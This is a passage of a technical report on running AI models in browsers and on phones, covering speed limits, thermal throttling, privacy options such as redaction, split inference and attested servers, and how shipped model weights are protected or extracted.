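Both papers base their main argument on an experiment with fusion, the merging of several small operations into one. On the RTX 5090 with Dawn, Maczan cut the number of dispatches from 876 to 564 while leaving the arithmetic almost unchanged. Speed rose by 53%, from 13.5 to 20.6 tokens a second, and the time to the first token fell from 71.4 to 41.6 ms. The shorter paper concludes that the number of dispatches is the bottleneck when a model serves one user.

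Reducing the number of dispatches helped, but WebGPU accounts for only part of the gain. Fusion removed 312 dispatches and saved 29.8 ms, or about 95 microseconds each. WebGPU itself takes 24 microseconds per dispatch on that setup, about a quarter of the saving. According to the longer paper, the rest came from Python and Maczan's own software, neither of which a web page would normally use. A smaller fusion test inside real browsers gave a 6% gain in Chrome and a slight loss in Safari. In Chrome, though, waiting for the chip took up nearly all of the measured time, which would have hidden most of any improvement. The per-dispatch times are useful to anyone planning a browser model, but the 53% figure does not predict what fusion would achieve there.

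### Browser speed against native speed

"Native" software runs directly on the operating system, but studies use the word for different baselines. In *GenomeOcean Anywhere*, Yang and Liu (2026) ran a 15-billion-parameter model of DNA sequences on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. They compiled the same engine, llama.cpp, once for Chrome and once as an ordinary program, and both versions used WebGPU. Chrome reached 71% to 76% of the native speed. This comparison isolates the slowdown caused by the browser itself, about a quarter, but does not measure how much faster NVIDIA's own software would have been.

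Yang and Liu also timed one component of the model by itself, from sending it data to reading back the result. A call took 2.3 ms, but the chip worked for only about 0.05 ms of that. The rest was delay, which a page incurs each time it stops to wait for the chip. Maczan measured a similar total, 2.1 ms, for a single operation timed alone in Chrome. An H100 does arithmetic unusually fast, so this fixed delay probably takes up a smaller share of the time on a laptop.

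Levine and colleagues measured the other gap, between WebGPU and the software that chip makers provide. They built LlamaWeb, which adds WebGPU support to llama.cpp, and ran a Llama model of about a billion parameters outside the browser on four graphics chips. They reported separate speeds for prefill, which processes the prompt, and decode, which generates the answer.

- On an NVIDIA RTX 5080, NVIDIA's CUDA software was up to 10 times as fast as WebGPU in prefill and up to 2.5 times in decode.
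- On an Apple M4 Pro, Apple's Metal software was more than twice as fast in prefill and about 50% faster in decode.
- On an AMD RX 7900 XT, AMD's own software always won, but WebGPU read prompts three times as fast as Vulkan did.
- On an Intel Arc B580, WebGPU beat Intel's software by 23% in prefill and 10% in decode for 16-bit weights, with safety checks off.

Browsers cannot turn those checks off. They are separate from command validation and guard against errors such as reading outside the page's memory. Levine and colleagues found that the checks slowed prefill by an average of 14% with 4-bit weights and 23% with 16-bit weights. The worst slowdown was 42%, on the RTX 5080. Decode slowed by only 5% with 4-bit weights and 1% with 16-bit weights, probably because it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

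The prefill figures also make the browser look faster than it is, because LlamaWeb can use the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits outside the browser, but stable browser releases did not yet offer that feature. In Chrome, LlamaWeb generated answers 54% faster than WebLLM, an established browser runtime, but processed prompts at half WebLLM's speed. Developers could therefore reasonably choose different runtimes for a page that summarises long documents and one that generates long replies, even with the same model and computer.

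### The memory limit on token speed

Decode has a ceiling that better code cannot remove. To produce a token, an ordinary language model uses every one of its weights, and the processor has to fetch them from memory each time. So

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

If a model has 4 GB of weights and the computer's memory delivers 100 GB a second, each token takes at least 0.04 s, so the computer can generate at most 25 tokens a second. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up 4 GB, which is about the size of the model that Chrome downloads. If the clinic used such a model to turn its bar chart into a 120-token paragraph, a visitor with this computer would wait at least 4.8 s for the last word.

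Prefill speed depends on arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth, because the processor can apply each weight it fetches to all the tokens of the prompt at once. Apple's M5 chip has 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4 (153 GB a second against 120), and Dataconomy's *Apple claims M5 runs AI models nearly 30 percent faster than M4* (2025) reports that it generated tokens 19% to 27% faster. The M5 also has new circuits for matrix arithmetic, and with these the first token arrived 3.3 to 4 times sooner. Apple also says that arithmetic speed limits the time to the first token and memory bandwidth limits the speed of later tokens.

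Storing weights in fewer bits raises the maximum possible speed, but actual speed may not increase. On mid-range devices, Levine and colleagues gained 53% in decode speed by going from 16 bits to 8 and another 8% by going to 4. Going from 4 bits to 2 made the model 17% slower, because the chip has to unpack the compressed weights before it can use them. Mixture-of-experts models do better by design because they read only some of their weights for each token. GenomeOcean, for example, uses two of the eight experts in each layer.

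A server has the same limit, but when it generates answers for 30 people at once, one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. The network round trip adds its delay roughly once per answer, because the server streams tokens as it produces them. For long answers from a large model, the server's advantage therefore grows with every token.

### Devices, heat and battery

A developer can choose the server's hardware but not the visitor's device. Levine and colleagues ran ten small language models on 16 devices from eight vendors. The fastest group, desktop graphics cards, generated over 100 tokens a second with the smaller models. The slowest group, iPhones and low-power Android chips, generated 4 to 17, and only four of the ten models fitted in memory. Safari on an iPhone allowed a page less than 500 MB of memory. Tests by Ng and colleagues show that the same device can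 be faster or slower than the server depending on its clock speed. At 5 Mbit/s, the TX2 beat the server with MobileNetV2 only at its higher clock speeds, and a phone in low-power mode lowers its clock speed.

Phones also slow down as they heat up, because they have no fan. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had each device write the same long essay 20 times, with one-second pauses between essays, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits. An iPhone 16 Pro peaked at 40.5 tokens a second, averaged about 25 from the third essay on, and ended at 23.7, which was 41.5% below its peak. A laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics chip, running on battery power, stayed at about 132 tokens a second throughout.

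A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra lost only 15% of its speed, settling at about 10 tokens a second. However, Tummalapalli and colleagues kept the screen off and made the phone read the prompt in small pieces, because earlier runs with ordinary settings had overheated it. With these settings, the phone took about 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt before producing its first word, while the iPhone took half a second. The team tested only one unit of each device, and they used native apps, so a browser might do worse.

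Even 20 essays may be too few, because they kept the iPhone busy for only about 11 minutes. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) tracked a phone for longer while it trained a model. The phone's speed took 32 to 38 minutes to settle, at about half the starting rate. Training is more demanding than inference, so the timings may not carry over, but a speed measured in the first minute is a poor guide to speed over an hour of use. After training stopped, the phone regained 95% of its lost speed within six minutes, but the operating system's heat indicator took 26 minutes to return to normal, so a tester who relied on it would wait much longer than necessary between runs.

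A device that runs more slowly from the start can generate more text overall. In a stress test reported by *EnerInfer* (2026), a device at full speed generated 690 tokens in 40 seconds before its case reached the temperature limit. An energy-saving setting generated 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds. The fast setting is better for a short paragraph, but the slow one may be better for a long conversation.

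The iPhone used 5% of its battery to write 20 essays, or about 400 essays per charge. It is less clear whether heat adds to the drain. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that throttling can raise total energy use because each task takes longer. On the S24 Ultra, however, power fell by 37% over the 20 essays, more than speed did, so each token took less energy at the end than at the start. That test was run with the screen off. Throttling is more likely to raise energy use with the screen on, because a longer task also keeps the display lit for longer.

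### Reporting the times

A single average conceals most of these effects. A useful report separates three conditions.

| Condition | Preparation | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Fresh browser profile, nothing stored | Download, compilation, loading and the first result |
| Warm load | Files stored, page newly opened | Loading, any repeated compilation and the first result |
| Warm run | Model in memory, first result discarded | One further result |

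Levine and colleagues found that compiling the programs for the graphics chip added 1 to 5 seconds to the first run. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (2026), which describes a threat detector for browsers, reports that a 2.44 GB model took 2.5 to 4.0 s to load in a fresh profile and 2.33 s on a repeat load, in Chrome on an Apple M3 Max. Those are good figures for start-up, but the weights came from a server on the same machine. Over a network, the paper estimates that the download would take about 20 s at 1 Gbit/s and more than three minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The server's settings also prevented the browser from keeping the file, so every visit would repeat the download and n would never exceed the number of requests made in one visit.

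For each condition, the clock should start when the visitor asks and stop when the result is on the screen. The measured time will be too short if the clock stops once the page has submitted its commands, because the chip may still be working, and too long if the page waits for the chip to finish after every operation, as Maczan found. For a language model, the report should give the time to the first token and the tokens per second separately, along with the lengths of the prompt and the answer. It should also list the device, browser version, runtime and weight format, whether the device was on battery, and how long it had been running.

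The slowest requests need separate figures because the median and mean can hide them. If 95 of 100 requests take 150 ms and five take 2 s, the median is 150 ms and the mean is 243 ms. The 95th and 99th percentiles mark where the slowest 5% and 1% of requests begin. Estimating them reliably takes many requests, since with only 100, the 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two. Percentiles of the separate stages also do not add up to the percentile of the total, because a slow upload and a long queue seldom affect the same request.

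Repeating a test 1,000 times on one laptop shows only how slow the test can get on that laptop. For local inference, most of the slow cases come from slow devices, so the sample has to include old phones and cheap computers in roughly the proportions in which visitors own them. Collecting timings from real visitors provides that mix but adds another upload to the list of data flows. These timings also leave out visitors whose browser ran out of memory or who closed the page during a 16-second download, so the report should count failed and abandoned attempts alongside the times.

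## Options when the model does not fit on the device

Some models are too large for any phone, and the browser runs out of memory. The clinic's risk model fits on every device, but suppose the clinic adds a box for questions about the result, and only a large language model answers them well enough. A visitor types, "I'm 58, my brother Karl died of a heart attack last year and my left arm hurts at night. Is 25% bad?" The company can limit what it learns from such questions in four ways.

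| Option | What reaches the company | What the visitor receives of the model | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small local model answers easy questions and passes on hard ones | The hard questions, in full | The small model, and the large one's answers | The time spent deciding or trying locally |
| A local program removes identifiers before sending | The question, minus the identifiers that the program caught | The removal program, and the large model's answers | The time to scan the text |
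| The device runs the model's first layers and the server runs the rest | Intermediate numbers, from which the company can often rebuild the question | The weights of the first layers, and the answers | Much larger uploads |
| The server runs sealed software | The question, in a form the operator should be unable to read | The answers only | A few round trips to check the server |

### Passing on the hard questions

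A router is the program that decides which model answers. Some routers choose from the text of the request alone. Others let the small model try first and pass the request on if its answer looks poor, in which case

average latency = local time + share passed on × server time

If the small model takes 2 s on every question and the router then sends the hard 20% to a server, which takes another 1 s, the average time is 2.2 s and a hard question takes 3 s. Sending everything straight to the server would be faster, so with these numbers the only reasons to route are privacy and the cost of the server.

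Sending a question to the server can reveal something about its topic, even to an eavesdropper who cannot read it. Suppose 10% of questions concern symptoms, and the router sends 80% of those to the server but only 20% of the others. Of every 100 questions, 26 go to the server, and 8 of those concern symptoms. An eavesdropper who sees the device send a question can therefore raise the estimated probability that it concerns symptoms from 10% to 31%.

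Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, measured this effect in a related setting, where routers choose between a cheap and an expensive model that both run on servers. At least six of the eleven systems Chen surveyed can record which model handled each customer's request, even when text logging is off. Chen ran 1.7 million real chatbot requests through several routers. One of them, RouteLLM, sent requests about harassment and self-harm to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. Chen's preregistered analysis gave 24 to 32 points, but because people reuse prompts, 61% of the harassment requests in the test data also appeared in the data Chen had explored beforehand. The 19-point figure is safer because it comes from new prompts only.

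The signal about any one person is weaker. From 20 RouteLLM choices, Chen could separate people who often asked medical questions from people who never did with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was below the 0.75 target set in advance, and the language models that labelled requests as medical had failed Chen's own accuracy check. The same mechanism applies to a router on a phone, though the size of the effect may differ.

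A router that decides by sensitivity reveals more. If the clinic's page keeps sensitive questions on the device, and a usage report counts four questions when the server received three, the company knows that the visitor asked something sensitive. One remedy is to send the same share of questions to the server for every topic. Chen found that this removed the gap when the topic labels were accurate, and about half of it when a lightweight classifier assigned them. On a phone, this would mean sending some easy medical questions to the server just to equalise the shares, or answering some hard ones badly.

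The page should ask visitors before sending their data, since uploading it silently would break a promise to process it locally. Visitors can check when the page sends something by capturing its traffic, but they have to trust the company with everything the router passes on.

### Removing names before sending

A redaction program replaces a name such as "Karl" with a placeholder such as "PERSON 1", keeps the list of replacements on the device, and puts the names back into the reply. Simple patterns catch phone numbers and email addresses, but finding names usually requires a small language model, because "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words. Chen cites PAPILLON, a research system that places a local model between the user and a company's larger model to protect the user's private information.

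The relevant measure is the miss rate, the share of identifiers that the program leaves in. Even a low miss rate can be a poor result for a long text. For example, a vendor could truthfully advertise that its program detects 98% of identifiers. If the program misses the other 2% independently of one another, and a hospital letter contains 20 identifiers, the chance that it leaves in at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

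To measure the rate, a tester writes texts with known identifiers and counts the misses separately for each kind, because a program that catches every phone number but misses one surname in ten can still have a good average. The texts should resemble what visitors type, including misspellings and names without capitals, since a rate measured on tidy hospital letters is a poor guide to the rate in a chat box.

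A medical question with every name removed can still describe a 58-year-old whose brother died of a heart attack last year and whose arm hurts at night. People who know the family may recognise this person, and a login or IP address sent with the text may also identify them. Deleting the age and the symptom would ruin the answer. Redaction therefore works better for tasks where personal details do not matter, such as correcting the grammar of a letter, than for medical advice.

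It is also the easiest of the four options for an ordinary user to check, because the page can show the cleaned text and wait for approval. The user still has to trust that the page sends only that text and that the company does not link it to a name.

### Splitting the network

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. In split inference, the device runs the first layers and sends the resulting activations to a server, which runs the rest. Activations are not necessarily anonymous, even though they look like noise to a person.

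The clinic's risk model shows why they are not. Suppose its first layer turns the twelve answers x into 32 activations:

h = tanh(Wx + b)

The company trained the model, so it knows W and b. It can undo the tanh function, which leaves 32 linear equations in 12 unknowns, and these normally have exactly one solution. With more layers, the company can instead guess an input, run it through the same layers, and keep adjusting it to shrink the difference between the resulting activations and the ones it received.

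*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved a stronger result for language models. It showed that the mapping from a text to a transformer's activations is almost certainly injective, meaning that two different texts never give the same activations. In outline, the proof takes two different texts and treats the difference between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic (very smooth), and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing on that set, and the paper proves that training preserves injectivity. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same activations.

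The result also applies to a split model. The later layers use only the activations they receive, so if two texts produced the same activations at the split, they would also match at the end.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that if a model is injective, only one input can produce a given set of activations, but that doesn't make the input quick to find. An attacker can search quickly because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker can try every possible first token, keep the one that matches, and move on to the second. For a 20-token question and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, whereas trying whole questions would take about 10⁹⁴. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact text in time proportional to its length.

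The theorem treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats in its summary of the proof. The theorem also does not guarantee that different texts give activations that are far apart, so noise added on the device could hide the differences. But noise also degrades the answer, and an earlier survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review rates such perturbation as low-overhead but weak protection. Without noise, a split server has the activations for every position and a copy of the device's layers, which is what the search needs.

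Splitting is also slow. If each token has 4,096 activations of two bytes each, a 250-token question becomes a 2 MB upload, which takes 1.6 s at 10 Mbit/s. Sending the text would take about a millisecond. The server can also read the answer, because it produces it. Moving the last layers to the device would stop the server from producing the words directly, but the server could still invert the activations to reconstruct the answer. Each token would also need a round trip, which at 50 ms limits the speed to 20 tokens a second.

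Splitting the model between the device and a server can save memory on the device, but it is a poor privacy measure. A visitor can confirm that the page sends numbers instead of words, but still has to trust the company not to search for the words that produced them. Splitting also reveals the weights of the model's first layers.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. In some schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum, so a server with whole-number weights w can calculate E(x₁)^w₁ × … × E(x₁₂)^w₁₂ = E(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂) from twelve encrypted answers, and only the visitor can decrypt the result. The company would not see the answers and the visitor would not see the weights. The visitor would have to trust only the encryption software. This is practical for a simple weighted score but not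 for a language model. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) write in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the best methods are many orders of magnitude less efficient than AI inference requires. They say that homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, which splits the work among several providers, can handle simple tasks such as generating a digital signature, but that modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation.

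### Sealed servers and attestation

The practical substitute for running the model on the device is a server that decrypts the request inside a trusted execution environment, which even the operator's administrators should be unable to inspect. Attestation gives the user's device evidence that it is talking to such a server. The server's hardware signs a statement of which software is running, and a verifier checks it before the device sends any data.

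Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. It works as follows.

1. Apple publishes the server software and enters its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software, in a public log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware takes the fingerprint of the software and signs it along with the server's public key.
3. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log.
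4. If it finds a match, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers with matching software can open it. Apple's original description, reposted on ComputerBase, makes this the central step.
5. The server processes the request in memory, returns the answer and keeps no user data. Only approved fields can leave in its logs.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel processors. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only versions that Apple has approved. In Google's data centres, attestation for parts that could leak user data if compromised relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or hacked supplier should not be enough to expose that data. Apple said that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. According to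 InfoQ (2026), Apple is also keeping its own servers and planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw, found by an outside researcher, in the program that sets up each server at start-up. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect the server's monitoring data to another machine. The researcher demonstrated the attack in Apple's test environment, not on a live server, and Apple awarded the researcher $150,000. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* reports that Apple has fixed the flaw. The case supports Apple's decision to publish the software, because an outsider was able to find the flaw. It also shows a limit of attestation, which identifies the software but cannot prove that it is free of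 bugs.

Google launched Private AI Compute in 2025. It uses a different chain of trust, which Anderson and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group describe in their review.

1. The phone's software contains a public key for Google's entry server. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key.
2. The entry server sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network.
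3. Borg Prime checks the attestation and issues a temporary token.
4. Keystore decrypts for the entry server only if it presents that token.
5. The entry server passes the request through other sealed servers to Google's AI chips, and the servers check one another's tokens.

Relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly hide the user's IP address from Google's servers. The main difference from Apple's design is in step 3, where Google's own system checks the attestation and the phone relies on the result. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects well against a rogue employee but that user data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

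Google commissioned the review, which took ten consultants 100 person-days. They found a timing weakness in the relays that might unmask users under particular conditions, but rated it hard to exploit. Messages also had no padding, so an observer could infer their length. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD-based platform. The consultants had no access to the systems, so they had to watch one crash test over a shared screen.

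*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and a new audit, and that devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. This verification would address the main weakness of the 2025 design. Google also plans to store users' context between sessions, encrypted with keys held only on their devices. Until now the servers have erased everything after each task, so the change would give a future attacker encrypted data to target.

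In both systems the user still has to trust the chip makers, because the hardware must process readable data and its designer could build in a way to copy it. The check should add only a modest delay. If it takes three exchanges of 50 ms each, it adds 150 ms, although Google's system renegotiates the session for every prompt.

Smaller services vary more. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) reports an outside check of the AI service Venice. The attestation was genuine, but the gateway assembled its code at start-up instead of running a fixed program with a recorded fingerprint, and the attestation did not show whether someone had added an administrator login key. Anyone relying on attestation therefore needs to check what the signature covers as well as whether it is valid.

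Protection also depends on who supplies the program that checks the server. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app that compares the server's attestation with values built into its open-source release. If any check fails, the app sends nothing, and the company cannot change the accepted values without visibly issuing a new version. The clinic's web page lacks this safeguard because the browser downloads the page's script afresh from the company, which could serve one visitor a version that skips the check. A sealed server would still protect that visitor from the hosting provider and the company's own rogue administrators, but the clinic would need an installed app or a browser that does the checking to protect the visitor from the company itself.

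## Protecting the weights of a model that has been shipped

A sealed server protects a visitor's data from the company that runs the server, whereas a company that ships its model has to protect the weights from the owner of the device. A phone's owner can copy an app's files, inspect its memory while it runs, or install a modified operating system that gives full access to both, so the company cannot rely on the phone to keep the weights secret.

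Encrypting the model file protects the weights from someone who copies the file but cannot run the app, but not from a determined user who can run it. The processor has to multiply the inputs by the actual weights, so the app decrypts them before the first inference, leaving them readable in memory. Computing on encrypted numbers would avoid this, but it is far too slow for large models. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also question the efficiency of encrypting large generative models, because the device has to load the whole decrypted model into memory for inference, which they consider impractical on small devices.

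Encryption protects the weights even less on the clinic's web page. The browser receives the weights together with the script that decrypts them, and that script must contain the key or fetch it, so a visitor can get the key the same way and decrypt the weights.

### What surveys of apps found

The first large count dates from 2018, when deep learning on phones was new. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, downloaded the 500 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories and searched their code for traces of known machine learning frameworks. Of the 16,500 apps, 211 used deep learning, up from 166 three months earlier. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of the models the team found, making the files hard to interpret, and encrypted 19.2%.

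*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. A scanner looked for machine learning libraries and model files, and classed a file as encrypted if its bytes looked almost perfectly random. It found 1,468 apps with models on the device. In 602 of these, or 41%, the developers had not encrypted the models at all. On Google Play, 26% of these apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, one of the Chinese stores.

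The team then ran apps with encrypted models on a device they controlled and looked for the decrypted weights in memory. They recovered 18 different models. Many apps license the same model from a supplier, so these 18 were used in 347 apps, about 40% of the 866 apps with encrypted models. The abstract gives a leak rate of 66%, which must refer to a smaller group of apps. Some developers had encrypted a model several times or had also encrypted the surrounding code, but the team still found the weights in memory.

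These counts do not form a trend, because Xu and colleagues counted models, while the 41% refers to apps. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent figure that looks much worse, with only 21 of 1,366 models encrypted. However, it covers only Google's TensorFlow Lite format and app categories related to image recognition.

A review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarises a larger study that Nayan and colleagues presented at the 2024 USENIX Security conference. Nayan's team analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. Taking models from the app packages worked for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of unique ones. More sophisticated methods, which read memory or side signals such as timing, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

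Encryption therefore makes theft harder, but how much harder depends on how persistent the thief is. Huang and colleagues tried the method from *Mind Your Weight(s)* on their 21 encrypted models and recovered a third of them. After improving the method, they recovered 19.

### A mismatch between attacks and defences

The May 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues covers 71 works, apparently 61 technical studies and ten earlier surveys. Of the 61 studies, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. Four of the attack studies and 27 of the defence studies concern model theft. Six attack studies and no defence studies concern adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a model err. The reviewers also found no defence against attacks that drain the battery or slow the device, although only one study demonstrated such an attack.

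The imbalance is probably real but smaller than these counts suggest. The search for defences used terms such as "obfuscation", "trusted execution" and "model protection", which favour work on theft, and no term such as "robustness" or "adversarial training". Researchers have published many defences against adversarial inputs for models in general, and the search would have missed those that do not mention phones or edge devices. Still, a company choosing protection for an app will find that most of these defences protect its own investment and do little for a user whose face-recognition app can be fooled.

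### Obfuscation

Obfuscating a model makes its file harder to understand while keeping its outputs the same or nearly the same. A developer can rename the layers, add branches that cancel each other out, or turn the whole model into program code with no separate weight file.

Sun and colleagues did not count obfuscation as protection, because a thief can run a model without understanding it. DeMistify, a 2024 tool that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, supports their reasoning. It reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 apps by running the relevant parts of each app's own code, which does not require the thief to read the weights.

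Compiling a model also hides less than developers might expect. Another tool in the review, REOM, converted 92.6% of 244 phone models back into a form that lets an attacker calculate gradients. Attacks that used gradients fooled the models 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without them.

Obfuscation takes little effort and may deter casual copying, but a company should not use it to justify shipping a model that it would otherwise keep on a server.

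### Watermarks

A watermark helps an owner prove theft afterwards. The owner changes the model so that it gives a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a secret trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. If a competitor's app gives the same wrong answers to inputs with the trigger, the competitor probably copied the model. The owner can check this just by using the app, so it works even if the copy is encrypted.

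Model owners normally add a watermark during training. Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that an app store could add one later, without the training data. The tool extracts the model from the app, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates which weights to change, and puts the altered model back in the app. It succeeded with 327 of 403 real apps, or 81%. Most failures came from apps that resist repackaging or use unfamiliar decryption code.

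The team compared 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones to decide when a match counts as proof. They set the threshold at 40%, so a suspect model must give the chosen wrong answer for at least 40% of the trigger inputs. In their tests, THEMIS's own watermarking method scored above 80% in most conditions and never below it.

Watermarking lowers the model's accuracy by an amount that depends on what the store knows. With plenty of suitable data, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point. When the store lacked even the list of labels the model could output, accuracy fell by up to 12.76 points, a loss that a developer might reasonably refuse. The watermark is also a deliberate error, which matters in medicine. One of the watermarked apps recognises skin cancer, and it labelled a melanoma as a different condition when the trigger was in the picture.

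It is unclear how well the mark survives attempts to remove it. Huang and colleagues found that it survived three attacks that train a new model on the marked model's answers. They did not test whether further training of the stolen model removes the mark, because they assumed that phone models do not support training. That assumption is weak because THEMIS itself makes such models editable and REOM makes their gradients available.

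### The whole model inside the secure area

A trusted execution environment on a phone can keep the user from reading the company's weights, just as one on a server keeps the operator from reading the user's data. Many mobile devices contain Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor between a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system.

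In 2020, Sun and colleagues thought it impractical to run entire models in the secure world. More than half of the apps they found used the graphics chip, which software in the secure world could not easily reach. Language models add a memory problem. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up 8 GB. If the secure world reserves that much memory permanently, the phone's other apps run short. If it reserves the memory only when needed, then preparing the software, freeing the memory, and reading and decrypting the weights can delay the first token by 11.6 seconds. Without a faster chip, the main processor also needed 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

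Wang and colleagues reduced both delays. A language model uses its weights in a predictable order, so their system can decrypt the weights for one layer while it computes the previous layer. It does the arithmetic on the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for matrix multiplication. The NPU's ordinary driver and the code it depends on total more than 60,000 lines, any of which could contain a security hole. The secure world therefore runs only a driver of about 1,000 lines, which starts the protected jobs. The ordinary driver, which stays outside the secure world, handles scheduling and power management.

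On a development board with a Rockchip processor, TZ-LLM's protection lengthened the time to the first token by 5.2% to 28.3%, depending on the model and the task, and slowed later tokens by 1.3% to 4.9%. The baseline was an unprotected version that also loaded its weights in stages. An ordinary app that keeps its weights in memory between requests would start sooner, so the added delay would probably be larger compared with that app.

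Wang and colleagues' design does not cover physical attacks on the memory chips, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. It also does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Both matter more for a phone than for a server in a guarded building, because the company is trying to protect the weights from the person holding the phone. The design also depends on the secure operating system, the inference software and the hardware having no exploitable faults.

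Few companies can use this option today. Huang and colleagues point to limited adoption on phones and to the difficulty of supporting models from outside developers. A web page cannot place its model in TrustZone, so the clinic would need an installed app and the cooperation of phone makers.

### Masked weights on an untrusted chip

Partition schemes are designed to run part of a model on a fast but untrusted chip. The secure area runs the steps that need little computation, such as normalisation, and sends the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip. Before sending a weight matrix W, the secure area disguises it with a mask that is kept secret from the graphics chip and the rest of the device.

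The simplest mask adds a matrix R of random numbers. If X is the input to the layer, the calculation goes as follows:

the secure area sends W̃ = W + R

the graphics chip returns XW̃ = XW + XR

the secure area recovers XW̃ − XR = XW

For example, let the input X be (2, 1), and let W have the rows (3, 1) and (4, 2). The correct output is (2×3 + 1×4, 2×1 + 1×2) = (10, 4). With a mask R whose rows are (5, −2) and (1, 7), the chip receives the rows (8, −1) and (5, 9) and returns (21, 7). The secure area calculates XR = (11, 3) and subtracts it from (21, 7) to get (10, 4).

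This method gives the right answer and reveals almost nothing about W to the chip, but it saves the secure area no work. Calculating XR took four multiplications, as many as XW would have taken. For a full-size layer with 768 × 768 weights and an input of 768 tokens, XR and XW each take about 453 million multiplications. The secure area cannot calculate XR in advance, because X depends on what the user types.

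A useful mask therefore needs a structure that allows it to be removed with little computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that seven published schemes build their masks from just four such structures.

| Mask | What the chip receives | How the secure area undoes it | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
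| Permutation Π | WΠ, with the columns shuffled | Puts the output columns back in order | Every column, in the wrong place |
| Scaling D | WD, with each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides each output column by that number | The proportions within every column |
| Sparse mask S | W + S, where S is almost all zeros | Subtracts XS | Nearly all the weights |
| Low-rank mask L = ABᵀ | W + ABᵀ, where A and B are very narrow | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | Everything outside a few directions |

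If the low-rank mask's factors A and B each have 768 rows and 2 columns, calculating XA first and then multiplying by Bᵀ takes about 2.4 million multiplications, half a percent of the original work. The mask changes the weight matrix in only two of 768 directions and leaves the other 766 untouched, although the result looks scrambled because every entry changes.

### Why the masks failed

Zhou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, proved that any efficient combination of the four masks has the form

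W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

They then showed in September 2026 that even this combination leaves enough structure to copy the model. Its weakness is that it largely preserves the direction of each column, meaning the proportions among its entries. Multiplying the column (3, 4) by ten gives (30, 40), which has the same proportions, and moving the column elsewhere in the matrix doesn't change them either. A sparse mask alters too few entries to change a column's direction much.

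A thief can often compare these directions with those of a public model, because many companies start from one and tune it on their own data. Tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the masked columns still resemble those of the public model.

Changing the masks regularly can weaken the protection. Designers do it so that an attacker cannot keep studying the same mask, but the weights underneath stay the same, so comparing several versions makes it easier to separate the weights from the masks.

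The team tested five published schemes and the full combination on ten model and task pairs, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They allowed the thief up to 1% of the original amount of training data in every case.

| What the thief starts from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The real weights | 91.1% |
| Masked weights, after the attack | 90.0% to 90.6%, depending on the scheme |
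| The public model only | 62.5% |
| Masked weights, used as they are | 39.6% to 41.1% |

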